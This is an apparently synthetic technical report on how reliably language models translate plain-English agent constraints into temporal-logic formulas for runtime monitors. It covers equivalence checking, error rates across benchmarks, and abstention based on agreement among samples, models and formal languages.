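# Confidence and Abstention When Language Models Translate Constraints into Temporal Logic

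## Temporal logic constraints and how a translation goes wrong

Software agents built on large language models can send emails, change database records and issue refunds by calling tools. The people who run such an agent usually write in plain English what it may do. A constraint is one such sentence, stating what an agent or robot must or must not do, and in what order. Software cannot enforce an English sentence directly, so engineers translate it into a formula of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing sequences of events. A program then checks each action against the formula. Writing these formulas takes training that most people who write business rules lack, and researchers increasingly use language models for the task. This report calls the language model, with its prompt and any surrounding tools, the translator.

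A formula can be syntactically valid and still differ in meaning from the sentence it translates. Researchers have therefore started to measure the uncertainty of each translation and withhold the uncertain ones. The benefit depends on how and how often translations fail, and on what happens when software enforces a wrong formula.

### One sentence, four formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, treats a run of a system as a sequence of steps. At each step some basic statements (atomic propositions) are true and the others are false. The usual connectives combine them: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then). Temporal operators reach across steps:

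- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never come, in which case p holds forever.
- p R q ("release"): q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, and forever if p never does.

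Signal temporal logic (STL), a closely related logic, attaches time intervals to the temporal operators and applies them to measured signals, so it can express constraints such as "within 60 seconds".

Take the constraint "Do not issue a refund before a manager approves". Let r be true at a step where the agent issues a refund, and a at a step where a manager approves. A translator might plausibly return any of these:

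1. ¬r W a. No refund until an approval. If no approval ever comes, no refund ever goes out, and the constraint holds.
2. ¬r U a. No refund until an approval, and an approval must come.
3. (¬r W a) ∧ G(r → X(¬r W a)). No refund until an approval, and after each refund the ban starts again, so every refund needs a fresh approval.
4. G(r → F a). Every refund has an approval at the same step or later.

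The most literal reading is ¬r W a, which serves below as the reference formula, the one a dataset or an expert treats as correct. The fresh-approval formula is defensible if the company wants one sign-off per refund, though that requirement is not in the sentence. G(r → F a) has the order backwards because it allows a refund to be issued before it is approved.

Four short sequences are enough to distinguish them all. After the listed events, each sequence continues forever with no further refund or approval.

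| Sequence | ¬r W a | ¬r U a | Fresh approval | G(r → F a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing happens | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| approve, refund | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| approve, refund, refund | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |
| refund, approve | violated | violated | violated | satisfied |

The empty sequence violates ¬r U a but satisfies the other three formulas. "Approve, refund" violates G(r → F a) but satisfies both ¬r W a and the fresh-approval formula. Adding a second refund, as in "approve, refund, refund", violates the fresh-approval formula but still satisfies ¬r W a. "Approve, refund, approve" satisfies all four, so a tester who tried only that sequence would not see any difference between them.

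Even specialists can easily confuse U with W, because the right choice depends on the kind of sentence. A robot that must "stay out of parking lot 2 until you reach house 4" has presumably been told to go to house 4, so U fits. A rule against issuing refunds before approval doesn't oblige a refund desk to obtain approvals nobody needs, so W fits. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses U for its "avoid until" pattern and notes that the classic 1999 catalogue of specification patterns uses W for the corresponding one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses both. Its worked example of refund-after-approval requires the approval to occur, while its formula for "refund only after a policy check" permits a session with neither a check nor a refund.

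### How software decides equivalence

Two formulas are equivalent when exactly the same sequences satisfy them, even if the formulas look different. For instance, ¬r W a is equivalent to ¬(¬a U (r ∧ ¬a)), which means that no refund goes out at a step if approval has been absent up to and including that step. If the shorter formula were the reference and translations were graded by comparing strings, the longer one would be marked wrong. Schön and colleagues therefore count a translation as correct when it is equivalent to the intended formula, and most recent work does something similar.

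Equivalence of LTL formulas is decidable, and several of these studies check it with an open-source library called Spot. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes the procedure. To compare φ with ψ, Spot looks for a sequence that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ and for one that satisfies ¬φ ∧ ψ. It converts each combined formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph of states that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if the run keeps returning to certain marked states. It then searches each graph to check whether the automaton accepts any sequence. If neither automaton does, φ and ψ are equivalent.

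In the refund example, the search finds no sequence that satisfies ¬r U a but violates ¬r W a. It does find that the sequence in which nothing happens satisfies ¬r W a but violates ¬r U a, and this sequence shows readers how the formulas differ. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but this rarely matters for a one-sentence constraint.

The check needs a reference formula to compare the translation with, so it can score a translator on a dataset that includes reference formulas but not on a new constraint that an operator types in. For a new constraint, two weaker tests are still possible, which check whether at least one sequence satisfies the formula and whether at least one violates it. A formula that fails either test is useless as a constraint, but all four refund formulas pass both.

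### From formula to monitor

A monitor is a program, compiled from a formula, that checks an agent's actions and blocks any that would violate the formula. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, does this when the agent calls a tool. Because an agent's sessions are finite, ContrAgent uses a version of LTL for finite sequences. A standard construction turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and, from each state, exactly one next state for each possible event.

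The monitor for ¬r W a needs only three states. It starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved", where it stays and lets every refund through. A refund during "waiting" would move it to "violated", which no later event can make it leave. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor checks whether r or a is true of that call and looks up the next state before the tool runs. If the next state is "violated", the call does not run, the monitor drops the call from its record, and the agent receives a message naming the rule the call would have broken.

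The automaton for ¬r U a has the same three states and transitions as the one for ¬r W a, and it blocks the same calls. The two differ only when a session ends in the "waiting" state, which ¬r W a counts as compliance and ¬r U a counts as a violation. Under ¬r U a, a session in which a customer only asked about opening hours would therefore violate the constraint. ContrAgent reminds the agent of obligations still open at the end of a session, so the wrong operator could also lead the agent to obtain an unnecessary approval.

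The formula G(r → F a) never blocks a call. After an unapproved refund, the constraint is pending because an approval might still arrive, and no finite sequence of events can rule that out. The monitor reports a violation only when the session ends, after the customer has received the money. Compared with ¬r W a, the formula is too weak because it permits "refund, approve", and too strong because it rejects the correct order, "approve, refund".

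If ¬r W a is what the company meant, the fresh-approval formula's only fault is that it is too strong. Suppose a manager approves a case that involves one refund for the item and another for shipping. The monitor allows the first refund and blocks the second until someone approves again. This error is visible, because an agent gets stuck and somebody complains. If the company did mean one sign-off per refund, ¬r W a is too weak. After a single approval at the start of a session, the monitor allows every later refund without raising an alert.

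In the finite version of LTL, X p requires a next step to exist, so the fresh-approval formula above is false for any session that ends with a refund. To avoid this, the formula must use ¬X¬(¬r W a) in place of X(¬r W a). A translator trained on infinite-sequence examples may not have learned to make this change.

A monitor always returns the same verdict for the same events. That is its main appeal over asking a second language model to judge each action, but it also means that a mistranslated constraint fails the same way in every session. ContrAgent's reported results depend on formulas that people inspected before use, and Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic formalization to future work.

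### How often current translators err

Published error rates run from under 1% to more than 70%, and the choice of test explains much of that range.

Schön and colleagues (November 2026) provide the best recent evidence on how well strong general models translate constraints. They compared two large cloud models, run once each, with their own translator, which is small enough to run on a robot. Their translator answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction rather than generating text, and a fixed program assembles the answers into a formula, so every output is well formed. It produced an equivalent formula for 80.0%, 66.3% and 95.4% of the constraints in three test sets. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, reached 88.5%, 73.3% and 96.2%.

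The first of those sets has 678 robot instructions with places and objects that the translator does not know in advance. The second has formulas, many of them nested, whose arrangement of operators never occurs in the training data. The third covers a mine rover with a fixed list of 36 propositions and eleven families of rules. A business agent with a fixed set of tools and short policies is probably most like the rover, so a frontier model's error rate would be around 3 or 4%. A policy with many nested exceptions looks more like the second set, where the same models got about a quarter wrong.

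Error rates are far higher in other tests. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 got 48% of translations wrong with twenty worked examples in its prompt. On the LTL portion, its error rate was between 50% and 65%, depending on difficulty. Quansah and Bonnah trained and tested NeuroNL2LTL on a corpus of 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields. It produced valid syntax for 93.7% of its test requirements but an equivalent formula for only 27.8%. The best of the general models they compared it with, all now at least two generations old, produced an equivalent formula for 15.4%.

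*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) also shows a gap between valid syntax and correct meaning. Adding grammar checks and relevant examples to Mistral-7B, a small open model, raised valid syntax from 10.0% to 92.8%, but semantic correctness rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%. Tools that force output to be well formed mostly replace obvious syntax errors with errors in meaning that are harder to notice.

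Quansah and Bonnah measured how hidden. Of NeuroNL2LTL's errors, 28.4% failed to parse, contradicted themselves or excluded nothing, and software caught those. The remaining 71.6% were satisfiable, non-trivial and wrong, which amounts to more than half of all the requirements in the test. The two researchers sorted 100 such formulas by hand:

- 41 had the wrong scope, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r).
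- 28 confused U, W and R, the same slip that separates ¬r U a from ¬r W a.
- 17 had a wrong, missing or invented proposition.
- 9 misread what a proposition stood for in the domain.

The other five fitted none of these groups. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found another kind of error. For one requirement, models often wrote the if-then in the wrong direction. In the refund case, a similar reversal might give G(a → F r), which requires the agent to pay out after every approval.

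Overlap between training and test data explains much of the variation between benchmarks. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) restricted a small model to the symbols that LTL grammar allows at each step. With 2,000 training examples, the model scored 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.1% on three standard datasets. When tested on a dataset left out of training, it scored 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%, respectively. The datasets contain thousands of English sentences but only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas, so a model trained on them mostly has to recognize which of a few familiar formulas a sentence paraphrases. Familiarity probably also explains why, on the benchmark where GPT-5.2 erred on 48%, a much smaller model fine-tuned by the benchmark's makers erred on about 2%.

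Many benchmarks also don't require propositions to be connected to a real system. They accept "eventually prop_1" as a complete answer, even if it doesn't specify which tool call or sensor reading prop_1 stands for. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflates scores across the field. A follow-up, *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect. Two earlier systems scored 95 to 100% with placeholders, but between 39 and 74% when each proposition had to name the right action and object. The paper's own system, trained to identify these actions and objects, reached 93 to 98%. For an enforced constraint, only the score without placeholders matters, because a monitor that watches the wrong tool can't enforce the constraint.

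Scoring rules also differ. Spot decides equivalence exactly, while the checker in the study by Wang and colleagues recognizes only reordered terms and a few standard rewritings, so it may mark some equivalent formulas as errors. Their benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, which no translator can satisfy at once. Some of the 48% therefore comes from flaws in the test, though nothing in the study suggests that most of it does.

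### Terms for accepting and withholding formulas

With error rates like these, an operator may prefer a translator that sometimes abstains, which means withholding a formula from enforcement instead of returning it. A confidence score is any number meant to rank translations from likely right to likely wrong. For example, if a translator writes five formulas for the same sentence and four are equivalent, the score could be 4/5.

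Suppose a translator gets 80 of an operator's 100 constraints right and 20 wrong, and the operator accepts only formulas that score at least 4/5. Say 70 formulas pass, and 7 of those are wrong. The system abstains on the other 30.

The acceptance rate, which Wang and colleagues call coverage, is the share of all constraints whose formulas the system returns, here 70/100, or 70%. Joint risk is the share of all constraints whose formula is both accepted and wrong, here 7/100, or 7%. The error rate among accepted formulas is 7/70, or 10%, which always equals joint risk divided by the acceptance rate (0.07 / 0.70 = 0.10).

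These rates are easy to confuse, but they can move in opposite directions. A stricter but badly designed rule might accept only 10 formulas, 4 of them wrong. Joint risk would fall from 7% to 4%, while the share of accepted formulas that are wrong would rise to 40%. A system that abstains on everything has a joint risk of zero. Neither rate measures the work that abstention creates. In the first example, someone has to deal with all 30 withheld formulas, of which 13 are wrong and 17 are right.

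AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong translation as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose higher scores mean more doubt, and two wrong translations score 0.9 and 0.4 while three right ones score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives six pairs. The wrong translation at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, for 3 points. The wrong one at 0.4 scores higher than the right one at 0.1, ties with the one at 0.4 and scores lower than the one at 0.6, for 1.5 points. AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can be 0.75 whether the translator gets 2% or 60% of constraints wrong, so it does not by itself determine how many wrong formulas a given threshold lets through.

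## Agreement among repeated translations

A new constraint has no reference formula, so a confidence score must be computed without one. One way is to run the translator several times on the same sentence and count how often the results mean the same thing. This requires no access to the model's internals. If ten runs give five different meanings, at least four of those meanings are wrong. All ten runs can also agree on a wrong formula, and the more often that happens, the less useful the score is.

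### From ten samples to a score

A language model writes a formula one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 0 the program always takes the likeliest token, so repeated runs give the same formula and their agreement means nothing. At temperature 1 it draws tokens at random with the model's own probabilities. With the temperature above zero, the method has four steps:

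1. Sample k translations of the constraint.
2. Discard those that do not parse.
3. Put equivalent formulas into the same group.
4. Compute doubt as one minus the largest group's share of the remaining samples.

Suppose a translator returns these ten samples for "Do not issue a refund before a manager approves":

| Formula as written | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬r W a | 3 | no refund until an approval |
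| (¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r | 2 | no refund until an approval |
| ¬(¬a U (r ∧ ¬a)) | 1 | no refund until an approval |
| ¬r U a | 2 | the same, and an approval must come |
| G(r → F a) | 1 | every refund has an approval at the same step or later |
| ¬r W (a | 1 | none, because a parenthesis is missing |

Nine samples parse, and six of those are equivalent to ¬r W a, so doubt is 1 − 6/9, or 0.33. Comparing the samples as strings would give five different answers, and the most common would account for only three samples. Doubt would then be 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, and half of it would come from different ways of writing equivalent formulas.

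Spot or a similar checker can group the samples. Equivalence is transitive, so each new formula needs only one comparison per existing group. The samples must use the same names for the same propositions. If one sample writes "refund" and another "refund_issued", the checker treats them as unrelated. A weaker checker also makes the samples appear to disagree more than they do. Wang and colleagues group samples with the same limited set of rewritings that they use for grading, which would probably leave the three spellings of ¬r W a in separate groups.

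Wang and colleagues keep invalid formulas and count each as its own group, which raises doubt in the refund example to 1 − 6/10, or 0.40. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa sample five translations per requirement and report the share of pairs that match. In the refund example, the nine valid samples form 36 pairs, of which 16 match in meaning (44%) but only 5 match as strings (14%).

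All of these scores describe the constraint rather than a particular formula. If a system draws one more sample and returns it, it could return ¬r U a while reporting a low doubt score that came from agreement on ¬r W a. It should instead return a formula from the largest group.

### Semantic entropy

The largest group's share ignores how the other samples are distributed. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced for free-text answers, takes every group into account. In its simplest form, if group i holds a share pᵢ of the valid samples, the entropy in bits is

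H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is zero when all samples agree and largest when no two do. For the refund example, the shares are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9, so H = 0.39 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 1.22 bits. Grouping by string would give 2.20 bits, and nine different meanings would give 3.17 bits. The original version weights the groups by the probabilities the model assigned to the samples, but these are unavailable for many commercial models, so counts are usually used instead.

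Two constraints can have the same largest share but different entropies. When six of nine samples agree, the largest share gives a doubt of 0.33 regardless of how the other three are divided. Entropy is 0.92 bits if those three all have the same meaning and 1.45 bits if they have three different meanings. A 6–3 split may indicate that the sentence has two plausible readings, while a 6–1–1–1 split looks more like scattered mistakes.

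The equivalence check for LTL formulas is exact, so any error in the score comes from the sampling. Comparing free-text answers requires a second model to judge whether they imply each other, and that model can be wrong.

### Voting to choose a formula

Researchers used votes to help people edit formulas and to choose among them before testing votes as a warning of errors. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that splits a translation into parts. For a requirement that two grants, g0 and g1, may not coincide until permission is given, one part pairs the words "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The tool queries the model several times, shows the version of each part that got the most votes, along with a confidence score, and lists the alternatives in a drop-down menu. The user can pick another version or edit the one shown, and the tool then asks the model for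 a new translation that takes the edit into account.

The tool's first translation was right for 16 of 36 sentences that five experts had written to be difficult. After at most three rounds of editing per sentence, 31 were right. Cosler and colleagues did not test whether the parts with few votes were the ones that needed editing, so the result supports editing translations in parts but provides little evidence about the confidence display.

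Their three runs at temperature 0.2 would also have hidden a lot of disagreement. Suppose the model gives W a probability of 0.7 and U a probability of 0.3 when choosing between them. Temperature 0.2 raises both numbers to the fifth power and rescales them to sum to one, which gives W a probability of about 0.986. Three runs would then agree about 96% of the time, compared with 37% at temperature 1.

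*SELP*, a 2025 system for planning robot tasks by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, chooses the formula automatically by voting. It writes 20 paraphrases of a command, samples 10 formulas for each, groups the 200 formulas with Spot and returns one from the largest group. Voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone navigation commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm.

Wu and colleagues reason that a translator with more than 50% accuracy can reach high confidence through majority voting. This requires accuracy above 50% on each constraint, not just on average. A translator that is right 88% of the time on every constraint would make almost no errors after a vote. Voting would not help a translator that is always right on 88% of constraints and always wrong on the rest, even though its average accuracy is the same.

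Mouzouni (2026) shows in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that if each sample is right with probability p above 1/2, the most common answer among K samples is wrong with probability at most exp(−2K(p − 1/2)²). For p = 0.7, the bound is 45% with 10 samples and 2% with 50. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, extra samples make it more likely to win the vote. This is probably why Wu and colleagues' system still got 2.0% and 4.8% of commands wrong after 200 samples.

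### How well agreement predicts errors

In *SCP-NL2TL* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues directly tested whether agreement predicts wrong translations in three formal languages. The STL and LTL sentences come from a benchmark of about 28,000 sentence-formula pairs, which Chen, Gandhi and colleagues created with language models and human annotators in *NL2TL* (2023). The pairs use placeholders such as prop_1 instead of real propositions. The third language, SpaTiaL, adds geometric relations such as "overlaps" and "is enclosed in" for robots that handle objects.

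GPT-5.2, with twenty worked examples in its prompt, translated the STL and LTL sentences. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model fine-tuned for the task, translated the SpaTiaL sentences. Each language has three difficulty tiers. For STL and LTL, the tier depends on the number of propositions in the reference formula (at most two, three, or at least four). For SpaTiaL, it depends on how deeply the formula nests and branches.

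In each tier, the researchers used 200 constraints for calibrating thresholds and another 150 for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. They kept paraphrases of the same formula on the same side of each split. To measure agreement, they sampled five translations per constraint at temperature 1.

The table gives the share of translations that were wrong before any withholding, and the AUROC of the agreement score.

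| Language and translator | Wrong, by tier (easy / middle / hard) | AUROC, by tier (easy / middle / hard) | AUROC, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL, GPT-5.2 | 42.3% / 43.4% / 55.1% | 0.614 / 0.644 / 0.693 | 0.655 |
| LTL, GPT-5.2 | 64.9% / 50.3% / 50.3% | 0.556 / 0.616 / 0.646 | 0.606 |
| SpaTiaL, LLaMA-3-8B | 3.7% / 14.9% / 30.9% | 0.773 / 0.786 / 0.906 | 0.867 |

For GPT-5.2, the score is only slightly better than chance. The score does worst on the shortest LTL sentences, which the model also mistranslated most often. Of the errors on those sentences, 52.9% were confused operators and 41.9% were wrong scope or nesting. Few other errors are possible in a six-word sentence, and the model tended to make the same choice each time.

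The much better result on SpaTiaL is harder to interpret because the language, the dataset and the translator all changed at once. Fine-tuning is one plausible explanation. A model that has learned a dataset's conventions makes fewer systematic errors, so more of its remaining errors are occasional slips that vary from sample to sample. GPT-5.2 had to infer the conventions from only twenty examples, and could misinterpret a convention the same way every time. The figure for the easy SpaTiaL tier is weak evidence because it is based on only seven wrong translations.

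Wang and colleagues also split the STL constraints by whether the samples agreed, and found that 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the samples disagreed and 37.5% were wrong when they all agreed. If the three tiers count equally, the overall error rate is about 47%, which implies that the samples agreed on roughly three quarters of all constraints. Around 60% of the wrong translations therefore had full agreement, so withholding every constraint with any disagreement would catch only about two errors in five.

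These numbers come from a year-old model that got about half of the test wrong. They may not carry over to a frontier model that gets 3 or 4% of simple business constraints wrong, because its mix of slips and systematic errors could be different. Wang and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned translator with an error rate of about 2%, but it made too few errors for a reliable AUROC.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that agreement may not become a better way to detect errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared errors that vary between samples with errors that recur in every sample. As models grew, varying errors became much rarer, while recurring errors stayed about as common or became more common. If translation follows the same pattern, a stronger translator will make fewer mistakes in total, but repeated sampling will expose a smaller share of them.

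### What more samples change

With five samples, doubt can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so many constraints tie. On STL, about three quarters of them tie at zero, and any threshold must accept or withhold all of these together. The strictest threshold that accepts anything therefore accepts the whole group, 37.5% of which are wrong.

Small samples can also miss real disagreement. Suppose a translator writes ¬r W a 90% of the time and ¬r U a 10% of the time. The probability that five samples are all ¬r W a is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With thirty samples, it is 4%.

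Entropy has a related problem, since its measured value grows with the number of samples. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had models write specifications in first-order logic for 161 programming tasks. For the same model and tasks, mean entropy rose from 1.436 bits with 5 samples per task to 2.839 with 30 and 3.168 with 50. Larger samples turned up more of the meanings the model could produce. Part of the increase is also arithmetic, because five samples can give at most 2.32 bits, while thirty can give up to 4.91.

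The usual calculation treats any meaning that has not yet appeared as impossible, so on average it gives too low a value. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on question-answering tasks and tested a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f₁ of the groups contain only one of the n samples each, the estimated share of meanings already seen is 1 − f₁/n. In the refund example, only G(r → F a) appears once, so the share is 8/9. Dividing the three observed groups by 8/9 gives an estimated total of about 3.4 meanings.

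A refined version of this correction brought ten-sample entropy closer to the hundred-sample value for all 20 combinations of model and dataset that McCabe and colleagues tried. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, points out that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, so the correction cannot remove the problem entirely. An operator who chooses an entropy threshold using five samples per constraint therefore has to keep using five, or choose the threshold again.

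Drawing more samples shows more precisely what the translator tends to write, but that can be a wrong formula. For one of Dai and colleagues' programming tasks, 8 of 30 samples shared the same wrong meaning and only 5 had the correct one. If the model really produces those meanings at those rates, the wrong meaning would lead even more clearly in 300 samples.

### Stability and fidelity

Agreement measures how consistently a translator gives a sentence the same meaning. It does not measure whether that meaning matches the intended constraint, because the calculation compares the formulas only with one another. Suppose a company wants a separate approval for each refund but writes only "Do not issue a refund before a manager approves". A good translator might return ¬r W a all ten times. Doubt would be zero, but the formula would be too weak because it allows any number of refunds after the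 first approval.

The prompt can produce the same effect. One of the example prompts for nl2spec translates "a can only happen if b happened before" as ¬a U b, which also requires b to happen. Every sample starts from the same prompt, so a model that follows this example would translate the refund constraint as ¬r U a each time. Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that all the samples share. The error may not recur with a different model or formal language, and translating the formula back into English at least allows a comparison with the original sentence.

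Disagreement can come from an ambiguous sentence rather than a translator's mistake. At least 9 of the 36 expert sentences in the nl2spec study were ambiguous. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant that b holds now or at the next step, while the tool required b exactly two steps later. When samples split between two readings, the operator can choose between them by answering a question about the sequence that the equivalence check finds. If the split is between ¬r W a and ¬r U a, the operator only has to say whether a session in which nothing happens should count as a violation, without reading either formula.

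## Agreement between different models and formal languages

When a translator makes the same mistake in every sample, a different translator may still translate the sentence correctly, and the two formulas will then disagree. An ensemble, which is a set of translators that differ in model, prompt or target language, exposes an error only if at least one member does not make it. Its value therefore depends mostly on how often its members mistranslate the same constraints.

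### What a second translator can catch

Suppose translators A and B each mistranslate 20 of 100 constraints, and the operator accepts a formula only when their two formulas are equivalent. To be pessimistic, suppose also that whenever both are wrong, they write the same wrong formula.

If A's and B's errors are independent, B is also wrong on 20% of the 20 constraints A gets wrong, which is 4. Both are right on 64, and they disagree on the other 32. The operator accepts 68 formulas, 4 of them wrong, so the error rate among accepted formulas falls from 20% to 5.9%.

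Now suppose A and B share 16 of their 20 errors. Both are right on 76 constraints, and they disagree on only 8. The operator accepts the other 92 formulas, 16 of which are wrong, for an error rate of 17.4%. B is as accurate as before, but comparing its output with A's now exposes only 4 of A's 20 errors.

Researchers usually describe the overlap between two translators' errors with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both translators fail on exactly the same constraints. If each translator is wrong on 20% of constraints, both are wrong on a share 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so 16 shared errors in 100 constraints correspond to ρ = 0.75.

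Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) prove a more general bound in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* for systems that revise a formula until it passes a set of checks. Suppose a share w of problems ends with a wrong formula that passes, and a new check misses a fraction m of those formulas. Then a share of at least m × w still ends with a wrong formula that passes every check, provided the sequence of candidate formulas stays the same. Because m covers only errors that passed the earlier checks, it can differ even when B's overall accuracy does not. In the example, m is 0.2 when the errors are independent and 0.8 when they are shared, with the same overall accuracy for B.

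### How much language models share their errors

Asking a second model helps more than resampling the first, but the two models' errors are still far from independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. On the main data set, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models.

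Writing programs is closer to writing formulas. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so rewording a translator's prompt probably adds little diversity.

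When two models both answer a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened 60% of the time on four-option questions, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. A formula can be wrong in many more ways than a four-option answer, so two models should make the same mistake by chance less often. But some mistakes, such as writing U instead of W, are likely from any model.

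Using models from several companies may therefore do little to reduce shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. If the errors of translators A and B had a correlation of 0.42, both would be wrong on about 11 of 100 constraints. If they always wrote the same wrong formula in those cases, 13.2% of the formulas they agreed on would be wrong. If they did so only 60% of the time, 8.3% would be wrong.

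Pairing a frontier judge with an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) lowered the correlation to 0.07. A difference in error rates can explain part of such a drop. If one model errs 5% of the time and another 25%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.40, even if the weaker model fails wherever the stronger one does. Two translators with those error rates must also disagree on at least 20% of constraints, and the stronger one is right on most of these, so checking for disagreement would flag many correct translations.

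Adding more models to an ensemble does not help with constraints that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the 15 models' average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%.

Even so, disagreement between models can help detect errors when their majority vote is inaccurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. Accepting only unanimous answers would therefore have kept the joint risk at or below 1.6%, though the acceptance rate would probably have been much lower.

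In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

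An ambiguous constraint would affect every translator in an ensemble the same way, because they all read the same sentence. Every competent model may return ¬r W a for the refund constraint, even if the company wants one sign-off per refund.

These measurements come from other tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how often temporal-logic translators share errors. An operator can measure this directly by running two translators on a few hundred constraints that have reference formulas, then counting how often both are wrong and how often they are wrong in the same way.

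### Contrapuntal languages

Dai and colleagues take a different approach. They keep one model and change the language in which it writes. Contrapuntal languages, named after counterpoint in music, are two small formal languages built for a single task, in which the same specification has differently shaped syntax trees. A syntax tree shows how an expression is put together. For r → a, the arrow is the root, and r and a are its two branches. The method has five steps:

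1. The model writes several specifications in ordinary first-order logic, and the program keeps ten valid ones as seeds. Some or all of the seeds may be wrong.
2. A solver cuts the syntax tree of each seed into fragments in two different ways. One set of fragments becomes the vocabulary of the first language, and the other set becomes the vocabulary of the second.
3. The program checks that both languages can express every seed and that no seed has a tree of the same shape in both. If a check fails, it tries other cuts.
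4. The model formalizes the original task again, ten times in each language.
5. The program expands the new vocabulary back into ordinary logic. It accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language, and abstains if there is no such pair.

For the seed r → a, the first language might have one symbol for "r → □", with a slot to fill, and another for a, which gives a tree with two nodes. The second language might have separate symbols for the arrow, r and a, which gives three nodes, so no renaming of symbols turns one tree into the other. If the languages differed only in their symbol names, the model could write the same formula twice under different names, and the comparison would be no better than an ordinary vote.

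The method is meant to prevent errors like the one on HumanEval/135, where a wrong meaning outvoted the right one by 8 samples to 5. The task asks for the largest index at which a list's entry is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The wrong specification is too weak, as a temporal formula can also be, because it allows the answer −1 for every list. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer should be 1 (counting from 0), but a faulty program that stops its search one step early returns −1 and passes the check.

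The correct seeds contain a fragment that allows −1 only when no entry is smaller than its predecessor. Both contrapuntal languages included such a fragment, while the pieces of the wrong seeds had different shapes in each language. The model used these fragments in both languages, and the matching specifications were correct.

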